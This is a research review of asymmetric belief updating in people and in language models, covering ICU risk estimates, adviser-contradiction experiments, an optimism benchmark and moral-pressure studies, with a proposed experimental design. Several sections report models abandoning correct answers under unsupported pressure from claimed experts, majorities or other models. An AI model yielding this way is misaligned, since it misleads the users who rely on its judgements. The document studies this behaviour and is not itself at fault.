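Trust asymmetry is one case of negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information more weight than good information of equal size. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, reviewed evidence for this bias from relationships, learning, emotion, first impressions and many other areas. People expect to be more upset by losing 50 dollars than pleased by gaining 50. In a diary study, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the day after. Baumeister and colleagues add that many good events can together outweigh one bad event.

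Baumeister and colleagues found hardly any exceptions, but they weren't trying to count them systematically. They gathered studies partly by asking members of a psychologists' mailing list, and they valued breadth over the quality of the evidence in each area. Some of the comparisons are also uneven. Lottery winners were no happier than other people about a year afterwards, while people paralysed in accidents were significantly less happy, but Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can establish that the two events are equal in size.

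Rozin and Royzman's *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* separates several effects covered by the term "negativity bias". A bad event can feel stronger than a good one of the same objective size, and the reaction to it can grow faster as it approaches. People also have a richer vocabulary for bad things. Rozin and Royzman consider the most important effect to be negativity dominance, which appears when good and bad are combined. Suppose someone finds losing 100 dollars exactly as bad as winning 150 dollars is good. Both together should leave that person feeling neutral, so if the person feels worse off, the loss has dominated. An agent with both warnings and reassurances in its record could show the same effect even if it weighed each item fairly on its own.

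Rozin and Royzman admit that good and bad events are hard to equate without a common scale such as money or temperature, and that psychologists have documented many positive biases. Much of the evidence for negativity bias concerns feelings, attention and memory rather than estimates of probability, and someone can dwell on a loss without overestimating the chance of another one.

Rarity could also explain some of the findings. In the experiments with shapes and pictures, the unusual picture had the stronger effect whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. According to In-Mind, earlier experiments of this kind generally used equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pictures and found no negativity bias. Bad events are rarer than good ones in most people's lives, so a tendency to notice rare things would look like a tendency to notice bad things. The experiments don't rule out an evolved sensitivity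 to bad events as well.

### Warnings are easier to believe

Not all bad news is evidence of danger. A report that a project failed last year, for example, may not warn of future harm. For *Posts of Peril* (2026), Burghardt, Fessler and colleagues trained a program to detect information about hazards in social media posts. Its scores did not correlate strongly with standard measures of sentiment and emotion. They also cite evidence that talk of hazards seems to make people more likely to believe a false claim, although negative emotions in general may make them less likely to believe it.

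Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, tested whether people believe claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits. They wrote each of ten facts in two logically equivalent ways. For example, one version might give the percentage of people who suffer harm from an activity, and the other the percentage who enjoy its benefit without harm. Each participant saw one version of each fact and rated its truth from 1 to 7. In a sample of 202 American internet users, the hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. In a second sample of 977, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. Neither result depended on any single statement.

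This design comes much closer than the trust surveys to comparing evidence of equal strength. However, it measures how far people believe a claim on first reading, not how they revise an earlier estimate. Readers may also draw different conclusions from the two versions of a claim. Fessler and colleagues point out that a statement about harm works as a warning and one about benefits as a tip, and a listener may have good reasons to treat them differently.

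Like error management theory, they explain the result by the unequal harm of two errors. Wrongly dismissing a warning was usually worse for our ancestors than wrongly believing one, while claims about benefits had no such consistent imbalance. McKay and Efferson's objection that unequal harm justifies only cautious action applies here too. Still, Fessler and colleagues asked people how likely each claim was to be true, so their result does suggest a bias in belief. The bias was slightly larger among people who see the world as dangerous, although the correlation was weak and the causation could run in either direction.

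People who believe warnings more readily may also pass more of them on. Fessler and colleagues had seven students judge 220 urban legends, and the students reported a hazard in 1,198 of their 1,540 ratings and a benefit in 375. Supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures also involved hazards more often than benefits, but the difference was smaller. The researchers can't tell how much of this imbalance comes from readiness to believe warnings and how much from the attention that frightening stories attract.

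Similarly, *Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports that people had more confidence in studies that found a health risk than in studies that found little risk. They also trusted animal tests of a food additive more when the tests indicated harm. This result also depends on people's existing opinions. In later experiments that Eiser and White describe, bad news about food colourings had more effect than good news only among people who already disliked them. For vitamins, good news tended to have the larger effect.

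A false warning can even increase trust in whoever gives it. Eiser and White report an experiment in which 64 people judged the managers of a nuclear plant after eight different incidents. In each, the managers detected a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly found nothing wrong, and were either open about it or not. Openly reporting a false alarm raised trust more than openly reporting a real danger did. Trust fell severely only when the managers missed a danger and concealed it. Overall, trust fell by an average of 0.19 points after correct judgements and 0.39 after incorrect ones, a difference that was not significant.

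A false alarm is evidence that the managers are poor at detecting danger, but also that they are cautious and honest. An experimenter who counts every error as evidence against a partner could therefore misread a sensible response. Eiser and White expect people to lose patience after several false alarms, but their experiments tested only one at a time.

### The good-news effect

When people learn about their own future, however, they often seem to revise their beliefs more for good news than for bad. This reported tendency is called the good-news effect. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their chances of misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, told them the average rate for each, and later asked for a second estimate. People changed their estimates more when the average was better than they had expected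 than when it was worse.

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) studied people's beliefs about their own intelligence and beauty. They ranked participants within a group, then told each one whether they ranked above or below another randomly chosen member. After good news, participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, they revised their beliefs erratically and took little account of how strong the evidence was. In a neutral version of the task, the direction of the news made no difference.

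Later experiments that controlled the strength of the evidence gave mixed results. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) had 326 people estimate the probability of four events. Two depended on dice, one on past temperatures and one on how well the participant did in a quiz compared with others. Participants received three messages about whether each event had happened, and each message had a two-in-three chance of being true. A "yes" and a "no" were therefore equally strong evidence, since one doubled the odds and the other halved them. Coutts also attached 80-dollar prizes to some outcomes at random, so the same message could be good news for one person and neutral for another.

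People changed their beliefs too little on average, often because they didn't change them at all, and they gave "no" messages more weight than "yes" messages. A similar imbalance appeared for dice rolls in which they had no stake, so neither hope nor fear explains it. The imbalance was larger for people who had received more "no" messages. Coutts also found a larger imbalance when people judged their own quiz performance than when they judged someone else's. Without the dice results, that difference would have looked like a bias about the self.

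An experimenter who asks only "Is this partner dangerous?" would run into the same problem. Because "no" would always be the reassuring answer, a general tendency to give "no" more weight would look like excessive trust. Asking "Is this partner safe?" in half the trials would let the experimenter tell the two apart.

Coutts also reviews other experiments in which people judged themselves. One found that people gave extra weight to good news when judging whether they had scored in the top half of an intelligence test, and that the imbalance shrank when they did the same task on behalf of a robot. Another experiment on relative performance found that people gave more weight to bad news. The direction of the effect is therefore unsettled even when people judge themselves.

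Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, studied only news about money. Participants judged which of two possibilities was true, with starting probabilities from one sixth to five sixths in steps of one sixth. Barron told them these probabilities in advance, so their own opinions about the starting point could not affect the result. In one version both possibilities paid the same, and in others one paid a larger bonus. Participants stated a probability after each message, and Barron fitted a version of Grether's equation with a separate evidence weight for each direction. If people reacted more strongly to good news, the weight would be larger for messages favouring the possibility that paid the bonus. Barron found no such difference. Updating varied a lot between people but was close to Bayes' rule on average, and no sizeable group consistently favoured good or bad news.

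Barron also had to correct for hedging. Someone who will receive a bonus if one possibility is true may understate its probability, because the payment for accuracy then pays more if it turns out false. The stated probability would look pessimistic even if the person's actual belief was not. Researchers who give a language model both a stake in the outcome and a reward for accuracy could create the same distortion.

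### The dispute over the two-estimate method

Critics have argued that the method of Sharot and colleagues can produce a good-news effect in people who reason perfectly. Suppose a careful driver thinks the average person has a 40 percent chance of having an accident of some kind, but puts their own chance at 20 percent. The driver then learns that the true average is 30 percent, which is good news because the accident is less common than they thought.

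A person whose beliefs about their own advantages haven't changed should scale the estimate accordingly:

$$\text{own odds after} = \text{own odds before} \times \frac{\text{odds of the true average}}{\text{odds of the estimated average}}.$$

The driver's estimate should fall from 20 to 13.8 percent. But in the original method, participants never estimated the average, and the true average was compared with each person's estimate of their own risk. Since 30 percent is higher than 20, the method would classify this as bad news and count the driver's correct revision as a move in the wrong direction. Such cases reduce the average response to "bad news". The opposite error occurs with people who think their risk is above average, but most people think theirs is below average, so the errors don't cancel out. Shah and colleagues raised this problem and others in *A pessimistic view of optimistic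 belief updating* (2016).

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, tried to answer these objections with a better design and explicit models. Their 27 participants considered 80 misfortunes. For each, they estimated the average risk and their own, saw a figure presented as the true average, and estimated their own risk again with all the earlier numbers still on the screen. The researchers secretly chose these figures so that good and bad news were about equally frequent and differed from expectations by similar amounts.

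Participants revised by 7.53 percentage points after good news and 6.45 after bad news. The formula above gives 11.04 and 11.97 points, so they moved about 68 percent as far as they should have after good news and 54 percent after bad news. A model that allowed different responses to good and bad news fitted the answers better than one that did not. A simpler model, in which people correct a fixed share of their error, fitted better still, and that share was also larger for good news.

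Kuzmanovic and Rigoux avoided the misclassification problem by asking people directly for their estimate of the average. But every event in their study was a misfortune, so good news always meant a number lower than expected. Any general tendency to respond differently to low and high numbers would produce the same result.

In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested the method with events that were neither good nor bad. In three preregistered studies with 300 people in total, they still found updating that looked biased, which hope cannot explain because the events were neutral. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis without a clear explanation. The remaining gap in Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's data could be real optimism, but their study included no neutral events, so we can't tell how large the gap would be without optimism.

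### Updating under threat

People seem to give bad news more weight when they are under threat. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett and colleagues (2018) used the two-estimate method with people who expected to give a speech in front of judges. The good-news effect disappeared in this group because they gave more weight to bad news. Among firefighters on duty, those who felt more anxious also gave more weight to bad news.

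The method's flaws matter less for this comparison, because they should affect threatened and unthreatened people alike. They could still distort the comparison if threat changes people's first estimates, for instance by making them think their own risk is closer to the average. The firefighter result is only a correlation, but it shows that the pattern also occurs outside the laboratory speech task.

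*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (Globig and colleagues, 2021) used a task that avoids the two-estimate method. The 91 participants gathered evidence piece by piece about whether they were in a situation that brought more rewards than losses or the reverse, and they earned money for judging correctly. People who had just experienced a social threat needed weaker evidence to conclude that they were in the bad situation. Globig and colleagues modelled the judgement as a running total of evidence that triggers an answer when it reaches a boundary. In this model, threat made bad evidence add to the total faster, relative to good evidence. This is closer to a change in how people weigh evidence than to a standing pessimism or a lower decision threshold.

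The threat was unrelated to the evidence participants were judging, so a single alarming event could change how a person weighs later information about something else. If a learner behaved this way, testing it only in calm conditions would miss the effect.

### Beliefs about bad people

Eiser and White quote an older claim by the psychologists Rothbart and Park that good reputations are "hard to acquire but easy to lose" and that the reverse is true of bad ones. Siegel and colleagues (2018) found in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* that bad impressions are easier to change than good ones. Their participants predicted whether two strangers would accept money to give another person painful electric shocks. One stranger demanded much more money per shock than the other. Participants saw the correct answer after each prediction, and from time to time they rated the stranger's character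 and how certain they were of that rating.

People were less certain about the worse stranger, and their opinions of that stranger changed more when they saw the stranger make new choices. This follows from Bayes' rule if people start out less certain of a bad impression, just as one more coin toss changes a prediction based on two tosses more than a prediction based on forty. Siegel and colleagues suggest that this flexibility helps people forgive someone they have misjudged.

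Both claims can be true in different situations. Rothbart and Park asked people how many acts it would take to confirm or overturn a judgement about character, while Siegel and colleagues measured how people learned from choices as they happened. Participants in the Siegel study also saw every choice the stranger made, however badly they thought of the stranger. In ordinary life, people may avoid someone who seems bad, and their impression then lasts because they get no new evidence.

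### Rival predictions for any learner

These findings give different predictions for a learner that receives equally strong warnings and reassurances about a partner. The table shows whether the warnings or the reassurances should change the learner's log-odds more, depending on its initial belief.

| Account | Partner seems safe | Partner seems dangerous | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
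| Trust asymmetry | Warning | Warning | Neither the prior nor the mix of messages |
| Agreement with existing opinion | Reassurance | Warning | A different prior |
| Rarity | The rarer message | The rarer message | Reversing which message is rare |
| Good-news effect | Reassurance | Reassurance | Removing the learner's stake in the outcome |
| Threat response | Warning gains weight | Warning gains weight | Adding or removing an unrelated threat |
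| Volatile bad impressions | Both have small effects | Both have large effects | More evidence behind the first impression |

If a learner gives warnings more weight than reassurances when a partner already seems dangerous, either trust asymmetry or a preference for evidence that agrees with its existing opinion could explain the result. Only results for a partner that seems safe can separate the two, because trust asymmetry predicts a larger response to the warning, while a preference for agreement predicts a larger response to the reassurance. The hazard-claim experiments also suggest that a learner may give a written warning extra weight because it finds warnings more believable, yet treat a failed check and a passed check equally. A test therefore needs both evidence that the learner observes directly and claims from someone else.

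## Experiments on how models revise stated judgements

The most direct test of whether language models revise their estimates unequally in response to evidence of danger and evidence of safety uses hospital records. Zeng and Zhang asked models for the probability that an intensive-care patient would need a mechanical ventilator within the next 24 hours, then changed the evidence and asked again. The danger is to a patient rather than to the agent or its user, but the task still measures how much a model revises an earlier estimate when new evidence points to higher or lower risk.

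### Patients who get worse and patients who recover

The records covered 2,000 patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. Zeng and Zhang selected 4,545 transitions from one assessment of a patient to the next. In each, they kept the patient's earlier readings and the model's own earlier estimate fixed and replaced the new readings with invented ones. The invented readings showed the patient's breathing getting worse or better by a subtle, moderate or strong amount. In one control version they repeated the old readings, and in another they told the model that no new ones were available. The model was Qwen3-8B, answering without written-out reasoning.

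| Strength of evidence | Rise after worsening (points) | Fall after improvement (points) | Difference (points) | Difference after headroom correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 | -0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 | 19.7 | 0.158 |

In percentage points, evidence of worsening moved the estimate further than evidence of improvement at every strength. After correcting for how much room each estimate had to move, the response to improvement was slightly larger for subtle evidence, but the response to worsening was still larger at the other two strengths. The average was not due to a few extreme patients. Under strong evidence, the corrected response was larger for worsening in 67 percent of transitions and larger for improvement in 27 percent.

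The controls show that the model was not simply reacting to new text. Its estimate did not change when the model was told that no new readings were available, and changed by less than one point on average when the old readings were repeated. The estimate also moved further for stronger evidence in nearly every transition. But it responded less reliably to improvement, falling in only 87 to 92 percent of transitions where the readings improved, while it rose in at least 97 percent of those where they worsened.

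Zeng and Zhang ran this test only on Qwen3-8B. In a separate comparison, they tested whether eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters predict what happens next better when shown their own previous assessments. All eight predicted worse, with average error rising by 0.4 to 3.6 points. This result concerns models clinging to earlier answers, so it doesn't show whether the other seven weigh deterioration more heavily than recovery.

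Qwen3-8B was also a poor forecaster. Given one case that led to ventilation within a day and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the case that led to ventilation only 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experiment therefore shows how estimates change in a model whose estimates barely predict patients' outcomes.

An inflated estimate can also outlast the evidence behind it. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, Zeng and Zhang kept the current readings fixed and changed only the number shown to the model as its previous estimate. Raising that number from 10 to 90 percent raised the new estimate by 26.2 points, or about 3 points for every 10. At that rate, an alarm that raised one estimate by 45 points would leave the next one about 14 points higher, even with identical current readings. Asking the model to judge the current readings first, or warning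 it that the earlier assessment might be out of date, reduced the old estimate's effect by little more than a point, and neither instruction made the model's predictions more accurate.

### Matched readings are not matched evidence

Limits on other readings, besides the 100 percent ceiling on oxygen saturation, also give reason to doubt that the worsening and improving changes were equally strong evidence. A patient on one litre of oxygen a minute can go up by four litres but down by only one. For someone breathing 16 times a minute, speeding up by 14 breaths is alarming, but slowing down by 14 would be catastrophic rather than a sign of recovery. Zeng and Zhang therefore kept all the invented readings within physiological limits.

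Those limits must reduce improvements more than deteriorations in patients who are already close to normal, and the reduction must be greater when the intended change is larger. This alone could make the imbalance grow from subtle to strong evidence, as it did, even if the model had no bias. Repeating the analysis using only the patients for whom all six changes fit inside the limits would help check this.

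Converting the shifts to log-odds raises another difficulty. The table below illustrates it by applying the two average shifts for strong evidence to two assumed starting points, and is not a reanalysis of the data. Both starting points are plausible, because an average fall of 25.6 points requires an average starting estimate of at least 25.6 percent, and an average rise of 45.2 points requires one of at most 54.8 percent.

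| Assumed start | After worsening | Move in log-odds | After improvement | Move in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 2.99 | 24.5% | 1.13 |
| 30% | 75.2% | 1.96 | 4.5% | 2.22 |

If the model's starting estimate is 50 percent, worsening has by far the larger effect. If it is 30 percent, the same shifts in points mean that improvement has the larger effect, because a fall from 30 to 4.5 percent takes the model from fairly unsure to nearly certain that the patient is safe. The two effects are equal at a starting estimate of just under 32 percent. The average shifts alone therefore can't show which kind of evidence the model weighed more heavily.

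The results by starting level count against the 30 percent row. Zeng and Zhang split the transitions into four groups by initial risk. Under strong evidence, the corrected imbalance was 0.324 in the lowest-risk group and 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067 in the others, in order of increasing risk. If patients who started low had moved as the 30 percent row assumes, their score would have been about -0.21. Below 50 percent, the headroom correction makes even a balanced updater look too easily reassured, so a clearly positive score in the lowest group probably means that worsening moved the log-odds further than improvement did.

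The correction errs in the opposite direction when the starting estimate is above 50 percent. A balanced updater that starts at 70 percent would score 0.21 for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and 0.08 for a ratio of 20. If the highest-risk group started above 50 percent, its score of 0.067 is not evidence of extra weight on deterioration.

So the imbalance, if it is real, seems to occur mostly in patients whom the model first judged to be at low risk. These patients probably also had the most normal readings, which left the least room for improvement. Bad news about them also contradicted the model's first judgement, so a model that overreacts to any evidence against its current view would produce the same result without treating danger as special.

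The choice of model also matters. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, whereas recent reasoning models calculated exact probabilities in an invented protein-classification task. When they could run code, the reasoning models also came close to the correct answers on versions too complicated to solve exactly. A stronger model might therefore show no imbalance if it knows how strong the evidence is. But intensive-care readings come without likelihood ratios, so any model would first have to judge how strongly a change in breathing rate indicates danger or safety.

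### Advice that contradicts the model

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of contradiction in a setting with no danger. The experimenters asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then showed the models an answer attributed to a second language model, along with its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 percent. The experimenters had invented the second model, so they could make it agree or disagree as they chose.

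The adviser's stated accuracy gives a likelihood ratio, which the hospital study lacks. Suppose a model is 75 percent confident in its answer and the adviser is right 70 percent of the time. Agreement should multiply the model's odds by 7/3, raising its confidence to 87.5 percent. Disagreement should divide the odds by 7/3, lowering its confidence to 56 percent. Both pieces of advice are equally strong evidence, and the model should keep its answer in either case.

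A language model tends to keep its earlier answer when that answer is visible to it. To measure the effect of the advice alone, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with "xx" in half of the trials. This removed the model's only record of its choice, which experimenters can't do with a person. The researchers still knew the model's initial confidence because they had already measured it from the probabilities the model gave to the two options.

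With the answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B (a small open model from Google) moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implies after opposing advice and 1.10 times as far after supporting advice. The figures were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times as large as Bayes' rule implies would take the model from 75 percent to 27 percent, and it would switch to the other answer.

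When an adviser with 50 percent accuracy, no better than a coin toss, disagreed with Gemma 3 12B, the model changed its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77 percent. Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because when its initial answer was hidden, the model also changed its mind in some trials without any advice. With an adviser that was 70 percent accurate, this threshold rose to 96 percent. A Bayesian would switch only if its own confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy.

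The two ratios are not a clear comparison of how models react to opposing and supporting advice. The option that a model chooses nearly always starts above 50 percent, so support pushes its confidence towards 100 percent, while opposition pushes it back through the middle of the scale. If a model is 75 percent confident and a 90 percent accurate adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 96.4 percent. Even a jump to complete certainty would be only 1.17 times the correct increase. The experiment therefore shows that these models overreacted to contradiction, but not whether they would also overreact to support if their confidence had more room to rise.

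The overreaction also depended on whether the model could see its first answer. Seeing it raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence by about 21 points and reduced the share of answers it changed after opposing advice from 85 to 39 percent. The added confidence roughly cancelled the overreaction, leaving Gemma's final confidence slightly higher than Bayes' rule implies. GPT-4o still lost far too much confidence even when it could see its first answer. A working agent usually has its earlier verdicts in its own record, so the condition with a visible first answer is closer to its normal situation.

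The boost disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. When agents hand work to each other, an agent may therefore keep its own verdict that a supplier is reliable, but drop the same verdict at the first objection if another agent reached it.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to whoever disagrees with them. They add that simple deference should also make a model overreact to agreement. They did not find this overreaction, although the ceiling makes it hard to detect.

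These results do not show a tendency to overreact to danger. A wrong answer about a latitude harms nobody, and another model's disagreement is a warning only if the current belief is that all is well. If the finding carried over to an agent deciding whether to run a file, the agent would overreact whenever a scanner of known accuracy contradicted its belief. It would look jumpy to an observer if it had believed the file was safe and the scanner flagged it. But it would also run the file too readily if it had believed the file was dangerous and the scanner cleared it.

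### Separate questions about success and failure

Another study looked for a lean towards hope or gloom before any new evidence arrives. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, business ventures, health habits and similar matters. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100. Their score is

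$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr),$$

and they call a model optimistic if it is positive. By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at -5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at -7.7. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it correctly and the score was zero.

The label "optimistic" is misleading, though. Removing the brackets gives

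$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100,$$

which treats success and failure exactly alike. A gloomy model that answers 40 percent for success and 70 percent for failure scores +10. A hopeful and consistent one that answers 70 and 30 scores zero. What the score detects is a habit of giving high or low probabilities to whichever outcome the question names.

Cho and Koshiyama's own breakdown shows this. GPT-5.4-mini had one of the highest scores, 13.1, because it gave good outcomes an average of about 57 percent and bad ones about 56 percent. They describe this as inflation of both rather than directional optimism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.4 percent for good outcomes and 48.9 percent for bad ones. These averages lean towards pessimism, but less than its score of -7.7 suggests, since both are below 50.

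The same problem affects Cho and Koshiyama's smaller trial of seven models. All seven scored as strongly optimistic when asked how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were, but six scored as cautious when asked how strongly they recommended acting and not acting. A model gets a high score if it rates both opportunities and risks as important, and a low score if it recommends neither course firmly.

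Even a real tilt in a model's estimates would not show that the model revises them unequally, since it can start too high and still adjust by the right amount in both directions. Many unequal past revisions could have produced the tilt, but a single estimate can't show what caused it.

Cho and Koshiyama ran one small test of revision, on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added a sentence to each scenario that made success look either more or less likely, such as "The founder has 10 years of industry experience" or a statement that the founder had never worked in a startup. The positive sentences raised the models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and the negative ones lowered them by 7 to 10. Both models, including the one that the benchmark classes as pessimistic, responded more to good news.

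GPT-5.4's estimates averaged close to 50 percent elsewhere in the study, so a lack of room to move up or down probably doesn't explain the gap for that model. But the gap could arise because one sentence is more informative than the other. Most people who start a company have never done so before, so learning this about a founder adds little, while ten years in the industry is unusual and informative. Nobody measured how strong either sentence was as evidence. The result still helps balance the hospital study, which points in the opposite direction and has the same weakness.

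Models also make mistakes when ranking evidence by strength, so small differences between their reactions to good and bad news are hard to interpret. In another part of the benchmark, the evidence for or against an outcome grew stronger in four steps, and the models' estimates should have risen or fallen with it. Five models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, moved their estimates the wrong way in 27 to 47 percent of cases. Qwen3-8B almost never did so with patients' readings, perhaps because numbers on a monitor are easier to rank than sentences.

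#### What post-training changed

To see where the scores come from, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two versions of each model have the same architecture and initial training.

| Model family | Pairs | Score before post-training | Change after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | -12.4 to +16.1 | -5.6 to -16.2 |
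| Llama | 4 | -33.7 to +1.9 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 1 | -17.5 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 1 | +8.0 | -2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score in every Qwen pair and raised it in every Llama pair. It did not always bring models closer to consistency. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, went from -12.4 to -21.4. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that post-training put more weight on truthfulness for Qwen models and on helpfulness for Llama models.

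Some of the figures from before post-training are unreliable, because base models often fail to give a usable number. Only 11 percent of the base Mistral model's answers were usable, and 58 to 63 percent were usable for the two larger Llama base models. The comparison is good evidence that post-training can change how models state probabilities, and that the effect differs between model families. It did not include a test of how the models responded to new evidence before and after post-training, so it can't show that post-training makes a model more sensitive to danger.

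Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, but the warning did not remove the problem. The model's average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its score of 10. Because the warning gave the direction of the correction, even a complete correction would only have shown that the model follows instructions.

### Moral judgements

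Moral questions are closer to the judgements that agents make about requests, because the answer is often that something is or isn't acceptable. Kim and Flanigan (2026) compared how nine models respond to pressure on factual and moral questions in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. After a model answered, they told it that experts or most people favoured the other answer, without giving a reason. They then counted how often it corrected a wrong answer and how often it gave up a right one.

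On factual questions, the models corrected 40 percent of their wrong answers and gave up 32 percent of their right ones. The average ratio of the first rate to the second was 1.58. GPT-4o was much more selective, correcting 21 percent of its wrong answers and giving up 6 percent of its right ones. On moral questions, both rates were 37 percent and the average ratio was 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to moral pressure regardless of its direction.

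A simpler explanation is that the models' first answers to the moral questions may have been unrelated to the benchmark's labels, since they matched only 50.3 percent of the time, which is what guessing would give. If so, pressure towards the label and pressure away from it are both just disagreement with the model's answer, and should change answers at equal rates. The study does show that unsupported disagreement overturns many moral verdicts. It would be more informative about danger if it counted pushes towards "this is wrong" separately from pushes towards "this is fine".

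Language models change some moral verdicts without any pressure. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling a personal conflict in the third person instead of the first reversed 27.3 percent of verdicts. To attribute a change in verdicts to a moral argument, an experiment has to find a larger change than rewording alone would produce.

Models also close a smaller share of the gap between their own view and an opposing one when the two are further apart. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and had them answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They then reminded each model of its answer and presented an argument for a different position. The models closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap when that position was one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 percent when it was at least four points away.

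The visibility of earlier answers may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that models overreact to contradiction. Wang and Koch's models could see their earlier answers, and in the latitude experiment, models were also much less likely to change their answers when they could see them. Both studies also found that it matters whether an answer is presented as the model's own. When Wang and Koch gave GPT-4o a position it had not favoured, it adopted the position in 91 percent of trials if they presented it as the model's own previous answer, and in 17 percent if they attributed it to another AI. In newer models, the gap was only 5 to 27 percentage points.

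The distance effect may apply only to moral questions. On 17 factual items, three of the four models that Wang and Koch tested showed no clear effect of distance, and the fourth did not change its judgements at all. Nobody has tested whether judgements of danger behave like moral or factual ones. If they behave like moral ones, a suspicious agent might respond more to "this is less risky than it looks" than to "this is perfectly safe".

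Wang and Koch had a model discuss a dilemma with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. GPT-4o became more confident in its first answer when one copy supported that answer and two opposed it than when all three supported it. It lost confidence only when all three opposed the answer. The smaller models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, gave way a little more with each additional opponent. Three warnings in a row may therefore have much more effect on some models than two warnings and a reassurance, even if those models weigh single messages fairly.

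Direct evidence on blame would need both favourable and unfavourable information about the person being judged. *BayesBench* (2026) includes both, and labels each detail of a personal conflict by whether that detail alone would make the narrator look better, worse or neither. The labels don't record how strong each detail is as evidence, so a larger response to unfavourable details could still mean that those details were stronger evidence.

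### Crossing danger with disagreement

Most of these experiments do not separate the effect of danger from the effect of disagreement with the model's initial judgement. Giving both warnings and reassurances to models that start out trusting and to models that start out suspicious would separate the two.

Suppose a model judges whether a partner is unreliable. The instructions say that unreliable partners fail three checks in four and reliable ones fail one in four, so a failed check has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a passed check has a ratio of 1/3. Earlier evidence puts the starting probability at either 25 or 75 percent, which keeps all the correct answers well away from 0 and 100 percent.

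| Starting probability that the partner is unreliable | New evidence | Relation to current belief | Correct revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Failed check | Disagrees | 50% |
| 25% | Passed check | Agrees | 10% |
| 75% | Failed check | Agrees | 90% |
| 75% | Passed check | Disagrees | 50% |

In each case, divide the size of the model's move in log-odds by 1.10, the correct amount. The result is the weight that the model gave to the evidence, and it should be 1. Write $W$ for the weight on a failed check (the warning), $R$ for the weight on a passed check (the reassurance), and add the starting probability as a subscript. Then

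$$\text{danger effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(W_{25} + W_{75}) - (R_{25} + R_{75})\bigr],$$

$$\text{disagreement effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(W_{25} + R_{75}) - (R_{25} + W_{75})\bigr].$$

A model that counts every warning double has a danger effect of 1 and a disagreement effect of 0. These values are reversed for a model that counts all contradicting evidence double. A model could also show both effects.

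Researchers could estimate the disagreement effect even from hospital readings of unknown strength, provided that a given change in a reading means the same for high-risk and low-risk patients. The estimate compares responses to the same failed check at the two starting points, and does the same for passed checks, so any real difference in strength between failed and passed checks cancels out. Estimating the danger effect requires known likelihood ratios, because it compares warnings with reassurances directly.

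A harmless version of the task would help to interpret the danger effect. The model could use the same numbers to judge which of two factories made a batch of tiles, with red and blue tiles in place of failed and passed checks. If it gave red tiles the same extra weight as failed checks, the cause would be something about the arithmetic or the wording. The result would point to danger itself only if the imbalance appeared with failed checks and not with tiles.

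The design should also vary whether the model can see its earlier estimate, because this greatly changed the results in the latitude experiment. It should vary the order of the evidence too. Sobotka and colleagues found that the estimates they decoded from models' internal activity depended too heavily on the first and most recent rounds of a game, so a warning that always comes last would look stronger than it is.

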